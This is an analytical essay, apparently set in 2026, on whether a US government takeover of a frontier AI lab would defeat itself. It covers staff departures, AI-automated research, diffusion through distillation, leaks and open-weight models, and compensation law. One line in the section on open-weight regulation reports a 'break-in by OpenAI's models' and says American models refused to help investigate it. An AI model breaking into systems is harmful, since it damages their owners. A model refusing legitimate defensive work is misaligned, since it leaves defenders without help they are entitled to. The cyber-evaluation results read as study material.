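Many staff support some forms of government involvement. Another open statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. By September it had 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). That is several times as many as *We Will Not Be Divided* had on the day of the deadline. A takeover meant to make AI safer might therefore drive out different people, and perhaps fewer, than one meant to remove restrictions on weapons.

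### Anthropic after February 2026

Anthropic found it easier to hire after the dispute. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates from workforce data that the company had 4,747 employees in June 2026, up 2,818 from a year earlier. Open positions had nearly doubled. Semafor reported in June that most of the company's fights with the White House, including the one over autonomous weapons, had improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to recruit.

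The recruits included some of the best-known people in the field. 新智元 lists Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who joined in May, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins and left Google in June. Two of Jumper's colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed. But Anthropic was already attracting engineers from its rivals before the dispute. *#2 AI Labs* had found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to one.

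Evidence on departures is thinner. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned publicly on 9 February, but that was two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum. No mass departure over the dispute is publicly known. Total staff numbers would not reveal a smaller one, because a company that adds 2,800 people can lose hundreds and still grow. Revelio Labs describes employee sentiment as neutral but declining. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei worried that new hires had not come for the company's mission. If he is right, those hires would have little reason to stay after a takeover that wiped out the value of their shares.

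Research did not slow down either. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it drops to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. Some of the acceleration began in late 2025, before the dispute.

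The intervals between releases were also similar. Anthropic took about ten weeks to go from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in the winter before the ultimatum, and about ten weeks to go from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 the following autumn. Version numbers are a crude measure, since one step can be much bigger than another.

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when Anthropic's models went through a "rough patch" and its revenue grew by 45%, which was slow for the company. Mowshowitz blames unpopular models, a strong release from OpenAI and problems with Fable's data-retention rules, and does not mention tired or angry staff. By November, Anthropic was ahead again on Epoch AI's index. The government did take up some of the company's time, as Semafor describes employees hurrying to Washington in June to deal with the export controls on Fable 5.

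Anthropic's hiring and absolute pace improved after February, while its position against rivals dipped and then recovered. This does little to refute the self-defeat argument, because Anthropic resisted and kept its two restrictions, which gave people who admired its stand a reason to join or stay. Those people would have had a reason to leave if the company had lost and had to retrain Claude for autonomous weapons.

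OpenAI is closer to a lab that goes along with the government. Some of its staff protested and a senior manager resigned after it signed with the Pentagon, but it still tied with Anthropic for the best model in October. Cooperating with the military therefore does not have to drive away the people a lab needs. But OpenAI negotiated its own contract and kept control of its research, so its staff faced a much smaller change than a takeover would bring.

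### Venezuela's oil company and the Manhattan Project

Neither company lost control to the state, so evidence about the effects of a takeover has to come from older cases. The standard warning is Venezuela's state oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela. In December 2002, its managers and workers joined a strike meant to force President Hugo Chávez from office. The strike failed, and by early 2003 Chávez had dismissed about 18,000 employees, roughly 40% of the workforce, including many experienced engineers and managers.

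The strike itself cut output from about three million barrels a day to well under one million in January 2003. The effect of the dismissals shows in how far production later recovered. According to the US Energy Information Administration, it averaged about 2.6 million barrels a day in 2004, compared with 2.9 million in 2001. The company had regained about nine-tenths of its output with little more than half of its former staff. Production then drifted down to below one million by 2019. The lost expertise contributed, as did years of underinvestment, the fall in oil prices after 2014 and American sanctions.

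Rising oil prices hid the early damage, since the state's income grew even while production stagnated. Some of the dismissed staff moved to Colombia and helped build up its oil industry, whose output roughly doubled between 2007 and 2013. An oil company can also withstand the loss of staff better than an AI lab, because its wells keep producing for years after the people who drilled them have left and its oil does not become obsolete when competitors improve their products.

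The Manhattan Project suggests that research can attract leading scientists and move quickly under government control. The US Army took charge of the atomic-bomb programme in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. It attracted many of the world's best physicists, including Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when the United States entered the war. The government set aside its usual caution about foreigners and political radicals to recruit people it badly needed.

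The state also gave way on control. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, planned to make the scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory army officers. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists the project badly wanted, objected that military discipline would ruin the research. Groves backed down, and the University of California employed the scientists as civilians. Groves also wanted people to know only what they needed for their own tasks, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held weekly meetings where the scientists discussed the whole problem. The state assembled a leading team partly by leaving it alone in the ways jhallard considers important.

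Chávez dismissed his experts, but a government that seized a lab would want to keep its researchers. A takeover should therefore do less harm than the Venezuelan purge, unless officials also tried to remove people they considered disloyal. The Manhattan Project recruited volunteers who feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not close, but almost no one else did. After Japan's surrender, most of the senior scientists returned to their universities within months. AI researchers might have a similar reason to stay if the takeover happened during a war with China, but not if it resulted from a dispute over contract terms.

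Physicists in 1943 also had no rival bomb laboratory to join, whereas an AI researcher in San Francisco can choose between several labs without moving house. The Venezuelan engineers are a better comparison here because they could work for other employers, though they had to emigrate to do so. The bomb programme was also largely new, so Groves did not have to win over staff who had chosen to work for someone else.

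The best evidence from beyond these two cases comes from privatisation, the reverse process. *The Productivity Effects of Privatization* (Brown, Earle and Telegdy, 2006) followed nearly all the manufacturers that began in state hands in four countries, and allowed for the possibility that governments had sold the more promising firms first. Privatisation raised productivity by about 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine, and lowered it by 3% in Russia. If nationalisation had the opposite effects, which is far from certain, it would slow a lab only modestly. But these were factories in former communist countries, and few depended on a couple of hundred people who could leave at any time.

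### When AI does the research

Staff departures would matter less if a lab no longer needed its researchers. Anthropic reported in its October share-sale filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If this trend continues, a lab might lose most of its staff after a government takeover and still stay near the frontier.

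The code figure measures a share of output and leaves out the work of deciding what to build, checking the result and discarding bad ideas. An earlier version, more than 80% in May, counted code merged into the company's production software, and The State of AI warns against using it to judge how many engineers the company needs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from the research that guides it. Claude could write all of the code and still need people to decide which experiments were worth running.

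The 26% figure is more relevant because it concerns who leads the work. But Anthropic had its own models rate the work, using definitions it chose, and Claude worked under human supervision. The figure also doesn't show how important each part of the work is, and the tasks that people still lead may be the hard ones. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such measurements inside the company.

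By a simple estimate, automation at August's level would give a government only slight protection against staff departures. Suppose that Claude-led work takes up 26% of the time needed to produce a new model and continues at full speed, while the rest slows in proportion to the number of researchers. If half of them left, the human-led 74% would take twice as long, and producing a model would take 1.74 times as long as before. The lab would slow by about 43%, compared with 50% with no automation. If Claude led 80% of the work, the same loss of staff would slow the lab by only 17%. The slowdown would be greater in either case if the best researchers left first.

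Faster coding can speed up research only so much, for the same reason. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled what Anthropic's rising code output implies for the speed of research, though others at METR disagree with his conclusion. In the discussion of that model, one reader considered a case where coding takes up half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed amount of both coding and other work. Even instant coding could then only double the number of projects. A company that produces many times more code than before must be using much of it for things that previously weren't worth the effort.

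METR's November findings suggest that AI is nevertheless doing more than writing extra code. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's own evidence, a staff survey, for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. The November assessment used much better data, although most of it concerned tasks with clear answers.

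An experiment in April 2026 provides some direct evidence about research as well. Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open problem in AI safety and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97% of the performance gap that the problem posed, in 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and a way to score the answer, and much of a senior researcher's value lies in choosing problems before anybody knows how to score them.

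Evidence from Anthropic suggests that people still limit how much work the company can do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. When hiring, managers now give more weight to judgment and independence and less to technical expertise. The company also fills a smaller share of its technical jobs with junior people. That may make it more dependent on its senior staff, because fewer people are learning to replace them.

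jhallard concedes that staff leverage may be shrinking, and calls it possibly the most important "depreciating asset" in the whole analysis. On this account, automation reaches support, operations and finance first, and then software engineering. Core research comes last, if it comes at all. The final 50 people in the building might have judgment that no model can copy, and they would then keep their leverage indefinitely. jhallard adds that nobody inside the labs knows which way it will go.

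With only 50 people to keep, the government could afford to pay them generously. Giving each of them $20 million would cost $1 billion, a tiny sum beside Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of compute commitments. But each resignation would do more damage, and these are the people whom money is least likely to persuade to stay.

Timing may decide whether departures would slow research before anyone resolves the argument about judgment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's figures forward and finds Claude leading most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection extends the trend a long way, given that it starts from almost nothing in February 2026. If Todd is right, staff could defeat a takeover by leaving for only about another year, and a government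 could wait that long. Until then, the labs still need people to build the automation, which OpenAI reportedly hired Weng to lead.

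## Where the capability goes: domestic rivals, foreign labs and open releases

A lab can lose researchers and slow down but still keep its lead if no competitor can overtake it. The third premise of the self-defeat argument is that a competitor will be able to, whether it is another American lab, a foreign lab or an open-weight developer. These competitors differ in how soon they could take the lead and in how much a government takeover would help them.

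### Displacement and diffusion

A lab can lose its lead through displacement, which happens when rivals advance faster without obtaining anything from it. In November 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 broke Anthropic's tie with OpenAI at the top of Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's models were as good as before, and as far as outsiders know, Anthropic had obtained nothing from OpenAI.

Diffusion is the spread of a lab's capability to others. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely available model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that several other labs followed within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. OpenAI kept its capability, but it was no longer the only company that could build such a model.

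Displacement changes which lab leads, while diffusion changes how many others can do what the leader does. A government that seizes a lab to get the best model can fail through displacement even if no files leak. If its aim is to keep a dangerous capability from others, diffusion can defeat that aim even while the seized lab stays ahead. The two problems also need different remedies, because guards and secrecy rules don't stop a rival from doing its own research, and faster research doesn't undo a leak.

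Labs overtake each other and open-weight developers catch up even without a takeover, so only the additional change that a takeover causes is evidence for the self-defeat argument.

### Rival American labs

Other American labs could take the lead most easily because they are already level with the seized lab or a few weeks behind it, so they only need it to slow down. They might also benefit if its staff or customers moved to them, or if the state shared its technology.

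A researcher who joins an existing rival knows which methods worked at the old lab and which failed, and can apply that knowledge immediately on the new employer's chips. A new lab takes much longer to catch up. Senior OpenAI employees who disagreed with the company about safety left to found Anthropic in 2021, and they needed about three years to build a model as good as OpenAI's best. Epoch AI points out that labs that are behind normally gain little overall from staff moves, because researchers move in every direction. After a takeover, most of the movement would be out of the seized lab.

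Customers can leave even faster than staff. When Anthropic had to switch off its two best models in June, businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms lost access too, and some had work interrupted. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers and keep an open-weight model in reserve, and note that many already do something similar because the market is volatile. They also cite a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models.

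Start-ups switch suppliers more easily than banks or hospitals do. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in the quarter after it restored general access, so a few weeks' interruption did not drive most customers away. A lab that released every new model late would probably lose more. Customers who leave bring a rival revenue and feedback but no technical knowledge, so they contribute to displacement.

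The state itself could also spread the lab's capability. jhallard imagines a government ordering a capable lab that won't cooperate to give its datasets, weights and training methods to a cooperative lab that is behind. The second lab could run the model within days, but would need longer to use the training methods because they depend on the first lab's model designs, software and chips. jhallard also warns that a state-backed champion might drive out its competitors and then make slower progress without competition.

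Written methods transfer better than tacit knowledge because people can copy them exactly and check whether they have followed them. Tacit knowledge usually passes between people who work together. An engineer who can tell from a graph that a training run is about to fail may not be able to write down how they know, and may not think to mention it until a colleague's run shows the same signs.

### What happened when governments forced companies to share

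The best evidence on forced sharing comes from patents. In 1949, the US government sued to break up the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones and made nearly all of its telephone equipment. The Department of Defense relied on the company's research arm, Bell Labs, and lobbied against the breakup. Under the settlement of January 1956, Bell stayed intact but had to license all its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3% of all unexpired US patents.

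Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other companies built on these inventions by counting patent citations, since new patents have to cite the earlier ones they build on. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical field that had the same number of citations before the lawsuit. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954, when Bell offered to license its patents. Over roughly the next five years, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than expected from the comparison group, or about 1,000 extra times.

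Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, established companies. Former Bell employees and their co-inventors did not contribute to the increase. Watzinger and colleagues infer that these people already had better access to Bell's technology, and that the order mainly helped inventors with no personal connection to Bell.

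None of the increase came in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Bell's own factories, so a competitor that used the patents had almost nobody to sell to. The order let many more companies use Bell's inventions, but Bell continued to dominate telephones until its break-up in the 1980s. An AI lab has no such captive customers, so an order to share its methods would threaten its position more than the order threatened Bell's.

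Bell Labs' transistor patents left out knowledge that other companies needed. The main patents were public by 1951, but in April 1952 Bell still held a nine-day course on the technology for more than 100 people from 40 companies, including a visit to its transistor factory in Pennsylvania. Thirty of the companies then paid $25,000 each in advance for a licence. Citations to Bell's transistor patents rose from 1953 and barely changed when the licences became free in 1956. Access to the technology, including teaching, seems to have mattered more than the price of a licence.

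The US government went further with German companies during the First World War, confiscating 4,706 German-owned US patents. It later licensed 1,246 of them to American firms on equal terms, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) used data on nearly 130,000 chemical inventions to compare fields with and without licences to American firms, before and after the licensing. They found that it increased invention by Americans by 20%.

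Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. The original owners still had their laboratories and chemists, and new American competitors may have given them a reason to work harder. American firms also found that they needed more than the patents. DuPont struggled to make dyes as well as the Germans did, and around 1920 it recruited chemists from German companies.

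These studies make it plausible that forced sharing would help a lab's rivals, but the 17% and 20% figures don't carry over to AI. Patent orders removed a legal barrier for companies that could already afford to build on the inventions. A start-up that received Anthropic's training code could not pay for the chips to use it. A large lab could pay for them, but it would still benefit from training like Bell's nine-day course. Bell wanted its engineers to teach that course, whereas researchers at a seized lab might do as little as they could to help rivals use the code.

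### How foreign labs could gain

Foreign labs start further behind and with less compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. A takeover could help foreign labs if researchers emigrated, if the seized lab's weights or methods became easier to steal, or if it stopped improving while foreign labs continued to learn from its models.

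The United States has driven a leading researcher abroad before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, and officials kept him in the country for five years before letting him leave for China, where he went on to lead the missile programme. China gained capability from his departure, but the United States remained ahead in missiles for decades.

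Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in 2025 alone. This counts arrivals, so it does not show that researchers already in the country are leaving. Pay gives them a reason to stay, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions have also stayed.

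Researchers who emigrated to countries other than China would not find a lab with enough compute to overtake the American ones, so emigration is more likely to produce capable labs that trail them than a new leader. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 and published their first model within five months, but the company has not reached the frontier.

Theft can move written knowledge much faster. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres over about a year, while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stealing a model's weights would take less time and give the thief a working model immediately, but the copy would not improve, just as it would not for a state that seized the weights.

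Foreign labs can also learn from a model without stealing anything, by training on its outputs, which is usually called distillation. Developers send the model many questions, save its answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek showed how well this works by training smaller models on the outputs of its own model, R1. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 72%, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

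Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, or training their own models on its outputs. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from its exchanges with Claude, while about 4 billion tokens of R1's outputs were enough to train a model successfully. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". The researchers did not prove this, and Z.ai did not respond.

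Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation lets a lab reach a given level of capability with several times less compute. That would reduce a tenfold disadvantage in compute without removing it. The lab's model would also still have to practise difficult tasks by trial and error, because copying answers doesn't replace that training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so far behind at exploiting software flaws. If so, a lab that relies on distillation can follow the leader closely but will struggle to overtake it.

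### Governments that want their own AI

The June 2026 export order gave other governments reason to doubt that they could rely on American models. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

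Galileo began offering services only in December 2016, and building a frontier lab may be harder. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all 50 top-ranked models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no other state is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. The main programmes they describe still rely on foreign suppliers.

| Place | What it is building or paying for | What it still needs from abroad |
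|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Its own open-weight models and a five-gigawatt AI campus, within about $148 billion of AI investment since 2024 | American chips, on terms that limit its work with China |
| Saudi Arabia | A state-backed AI company, HUMAIN, with more than $100 billion planned | Technology governed by American rules |
| European Union | Four or five computing centres with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips |
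| United Kingdom | A £750 million supercomputer by 2030 and a national open-weight model | Access to American frontier models |
| India | Models for Indian languages | Foreign capital and chips |
| Japan | Domestic models and compute as a fallback | Global supply chains |

Each European centre would have less than a fifth of the roughly 550,000 chips in Colossus 2, the data centre Elon Musk's company already runs. Britain's current AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about five megawatts of power, while a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. About 70% of the national projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have foreign partners, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

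Most of this spending began before June 2026, which suggests a long-standing worry about dependence rather than a reaction to the order. Britain published its hardware plan that month, but it had already promised in early 2025 to expand public computing and had launched the investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026. The European and Emirati programmes are also older. A permanent American takeover might make allies spend more, but the centres they are building now would take years to produce a rival lab.

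Other states can more easily run models that somebody else has trained. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a secure national system for running them at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, a number that a small country can afford. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability also halves about every eight months, so a determined state can train something like last year's model itself. Allied governments would therefore gain capability after an American takeover, but probably from Chinese weights.

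### Open-weight releases

Capability reaches the public as downloadable weights when a developer publishes a model, when somebody leaks one, or when an open-weight developer independently catches up with a closed lab. In every case the release is irreversible because, as AISI points out, nobody can withdraw or monitor the copies.

Whether a company deliberately publishes its models depends on its strategy, which changes often. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open models "the path forward" in 2024, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases, while Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1. The Chinese government could order its companies to stop publishing. An American takeover would not directly affect these decisions, though researchers who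 left a seized lab might found or join a company that publishes its weights.

People who leak a model usually have permission to use it. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared for early testing. If a state passed a seized model to several agencies and contractors, more people would be able to leak it. Some of the lab's staff might also have a motive to leak it, if they thought the government should not control it alone.

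Competitors can catch up independently partly because a successful product shows them what is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out how and close the gap. Even a developer that learned the method on the first day would need perhaps three months to train a new model.

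The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how far open-weight models had advanced on dangerous tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on the ExploitBench benchmark, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 never gained full control through any of the 41 browser flaws tested.

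On the 32-step simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to break into. The evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from those models.

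TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, then ran Kimi K3 on its own computers. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on them, and closed models began solving them in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve finding new flaws in real software.

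GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model, has done more. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were in its public code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

All of this happened without a government takeover of any lab. Open-weight developers would probably keep catching up whatever Washington did, so their progress mostly limits how long a seized lab could move slowly before losing its lead. Critics who blame a takeover for this kind of diffusion would have to show that it helped those developers catch up faster.

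### Whether state control could slow the spread

A government might instead slow competitors down. It could guard the weights as it guards weapon designs, forbid staff to publish research, require security clearances and withdraw the best models from public use. Competitors could then no longer train on those models' outputs, and outsiders would learn less about which new methods worked.

Government secrecy orders have sometimes worked. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep thousands of patent applications secret. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders largely kept the inventions out of public view, and that fewer later inventions built on them. The Bell settlement, by contrast, encouraged other people to build on existing work. But the wartime orders could cover every American inventor in a field, while a takeover of one lab leaves its competitors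 free to publish and sell.

The delay could be large if foreign developers depend heavily on distillation. Suppose distillation lets them reach a given capability with a third of the compute. If better training methods halve the compute needed every eight months, they would take about 13 months to make up for the loss of distillation, or less if the developers also bought more chips. This estimate assumes that the developers could not switch to another lab's model. If the state withdrew Claude but OpenAI and Google kept selling access to their models, the developers would lose much less.

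The British government's experience with encryption shows why secrecy may not preserve a lead. By the mid-1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main methods of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely. The agency kept them secret until 1997, but American academics discovered the same methods independently in 1976 and 1977 and published them. GCHQ's lead lasted only a few years, and other people built the industry.

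Governments also lose secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had taken from the National Security Agency, and criminals and foreign governments soon used them in attacks around the world. A government lab might be harder to break into than a private one, but it would attract more determined spies.

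Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restrictions on closed models no longer make much difference because open ones have caught up. In the July test, the best American models were still well ahead on the hardest tasks, so his claim was overstated when he wrote it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue more convincingly that even restrictions that eventually fail can deny an attacker or a rival the best models for months, which is valuable while capability is growing quickly.

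The Trump administration appears to be considering regulation of open-weight models too, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). In July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued in a joint statement that defenders need open models as capable as those attackers have. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had just used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after American models refused to help. A ban could keep American companies from using Chinese weights, but it would not remove the copies held abroad.

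Diffusion can also benefit the state. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights suit governments because no supplier can withdraw them or dictate how they are used. Grogan overstates how close open models are to the frontier, but a government that needs control more than the best performance could get that control from open weights without seizing a lab.

The counter-case is therefore strongest when a government controls every leading American lab and cares more about keeping capability from others than about staying ahead. If it controls only one lab, the measures that reduce diffusion tend to increase displacement. Withdrawing the lab's models from the public would end customer feedback, and strict secrecy would slow its researchers, while rivals continued at their usual speed.

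### The fastest route and the best evidenced

The table compares how quickly each route could work and how good the evidence for it is. The times are rough estimates, counted from when a takeover begins to affect the lab.

| Route | Main effect | Likely time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American rival keeps advancing | Displacement | Immediate if already level, otherwise weeks to years | Strong: the lead changes hands often |
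| Customers switch | Displacement | Days to months | Moderate on their options, weak on how many would go |
| Staff join a rival | Both | Weeks to months | Strong that they can move, weak on how much it helps |
| The state shares files with a favoured company | Diffusion | Days for weights, months for methods | Good for patents, indirect for AI |
| Somebody leaks or steals weights | Diffusion | Hours to days | A few leaks, mostly of less advanced models |
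| Developers train on the lab's outputs | Diffusion | Months | Experiments and unproven accusations |
| Open-weight developers catch up | Mainly diffusion | Two to seven months | Strong: repeated tests by several organisations |
| Researchers emigrate | Diffusion | Years | Weak |
| Allied governments build their own labs | Diffusion | Many years | Good on plans, weak on results |

A leak of the weights is the fastest way for capability to spread, but it is unpredictable and the leaked model would soon be out of date. The lead would move fastest to another American lab, which could take it immediately if the two were level. Open-weight developers catching up is the route with the best evidence, since several organisations have measured it repeatedly. It also depends least on a takeover, because it is already happening.

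## What shareholders would be paid

Investors have reason to fear a takeover only if the government would pay them less than their shares are worth. The self-defeat argument's fourth premise, that a takeover would scare investors away from the whole sector, therefore depends partly on compensation law. Most of that law comes from disputes over farms, harbours and coal mines, because the United States has never taken over a company nearly as valuable as a frontier lab.

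### What just compensation leaves out

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts normally interpret this as fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash. For a listed company such as Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the share price is the obvious starting point.

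Owners often lose more than the government pays them. In 1917, the government took a Maryland family's land for a weapons-testing ground. The family had grown a special grade of corn there for canning, and their business ended because they could not find suitable land elsewhere. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court held that the government owed them for the land but not for the business. The Court later described losses that reflect an owner's particular needs or attachments as "part of the burden of common citizenship". A founder who cares more about controlling a lab than about money would receive nothing extra for losing control.

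The government also does not have to pay for contracts that its action ruins. In 1918, it requisitioned a steel company's whole output for the year, and a trading company called Omnia lost its right to buy some of the steel below the market price. The Supreme Court refused Omnia compensation in 1923 because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, rent chips to it and resell its models. If the government took over Anthropic, they would receive the value of their shares, but probably nothing for the business they had hoped to do with it.

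The Pentagon's need for a lab's model would not raise the compensation owed to the lab's shareholders. When the Army requisitioned a tugboat in 1942, the government's earlier purchases had already pushed up the price of tugs in New York Harbor. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Cors* (1949) that the owner could not claim the part of the increase that came from the government's special demand.

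Compensation at market value would favour the owners in one respect, because a lab's share price includes the expected work of its researchers, whom the state cannot take. If the state paid the full price and half of the researchers resigned soon after, it could not claim a refund.

### Who sets the price, and on what date

Congress cannot set the amount of compensation. In 1893, the Supreme Court struck down a law that excluded a company's right to collect tolls from the price the government would pay for its lock and dam on the Monongahela River. The Court held that judges decide what counts as just compensation. By the same reasoning, Congress could not order a court to count only the value of a lab's chips and ignore its business. Most large claims against the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge decides without a jury.

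Congress has some choice over how and when to pay. The government can take property first and pay later, as long as it adds interest. In the 1970s, Congress transferred the lines of several bankrupt north-eastern railways to a new company, Conrail, and planned to pay the old owners in Conrail securities. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1974 because the owners could still sue for cash to cover any shortfall. Conrail took over the lines in April 1976, but Penn Central, the largest of the railways, settled, for about $2.1 billion, only in late 1980.

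Courts value property as of the date of the taking. This normally protects both sides, since the owner bears the risk of a fall in value before that date and the government bears it afterwards. But if officials threaten a lab for six months before seizing it, their threats may lower the price the government has to pay.

In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court held that once the government is committed to a project, the valuation of property taken for it must exclude any fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking. Otherwise an agency could threaten to build a reservoir, wait for land prices to collapse and buy the land for less.

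In a case about a lab, the two sides would argue mostly over when the government was "committed" to the takeover. The government would say it was committed only when Congress passed the law authorising the seizure. The shareholders would date the commitment from the first serious threat, months earlier. They would struggle to use Hegseth's ultimatum in February 2026 as that date, because he threatened to compel Anthropic to supply a model and did not propose to buy the company.

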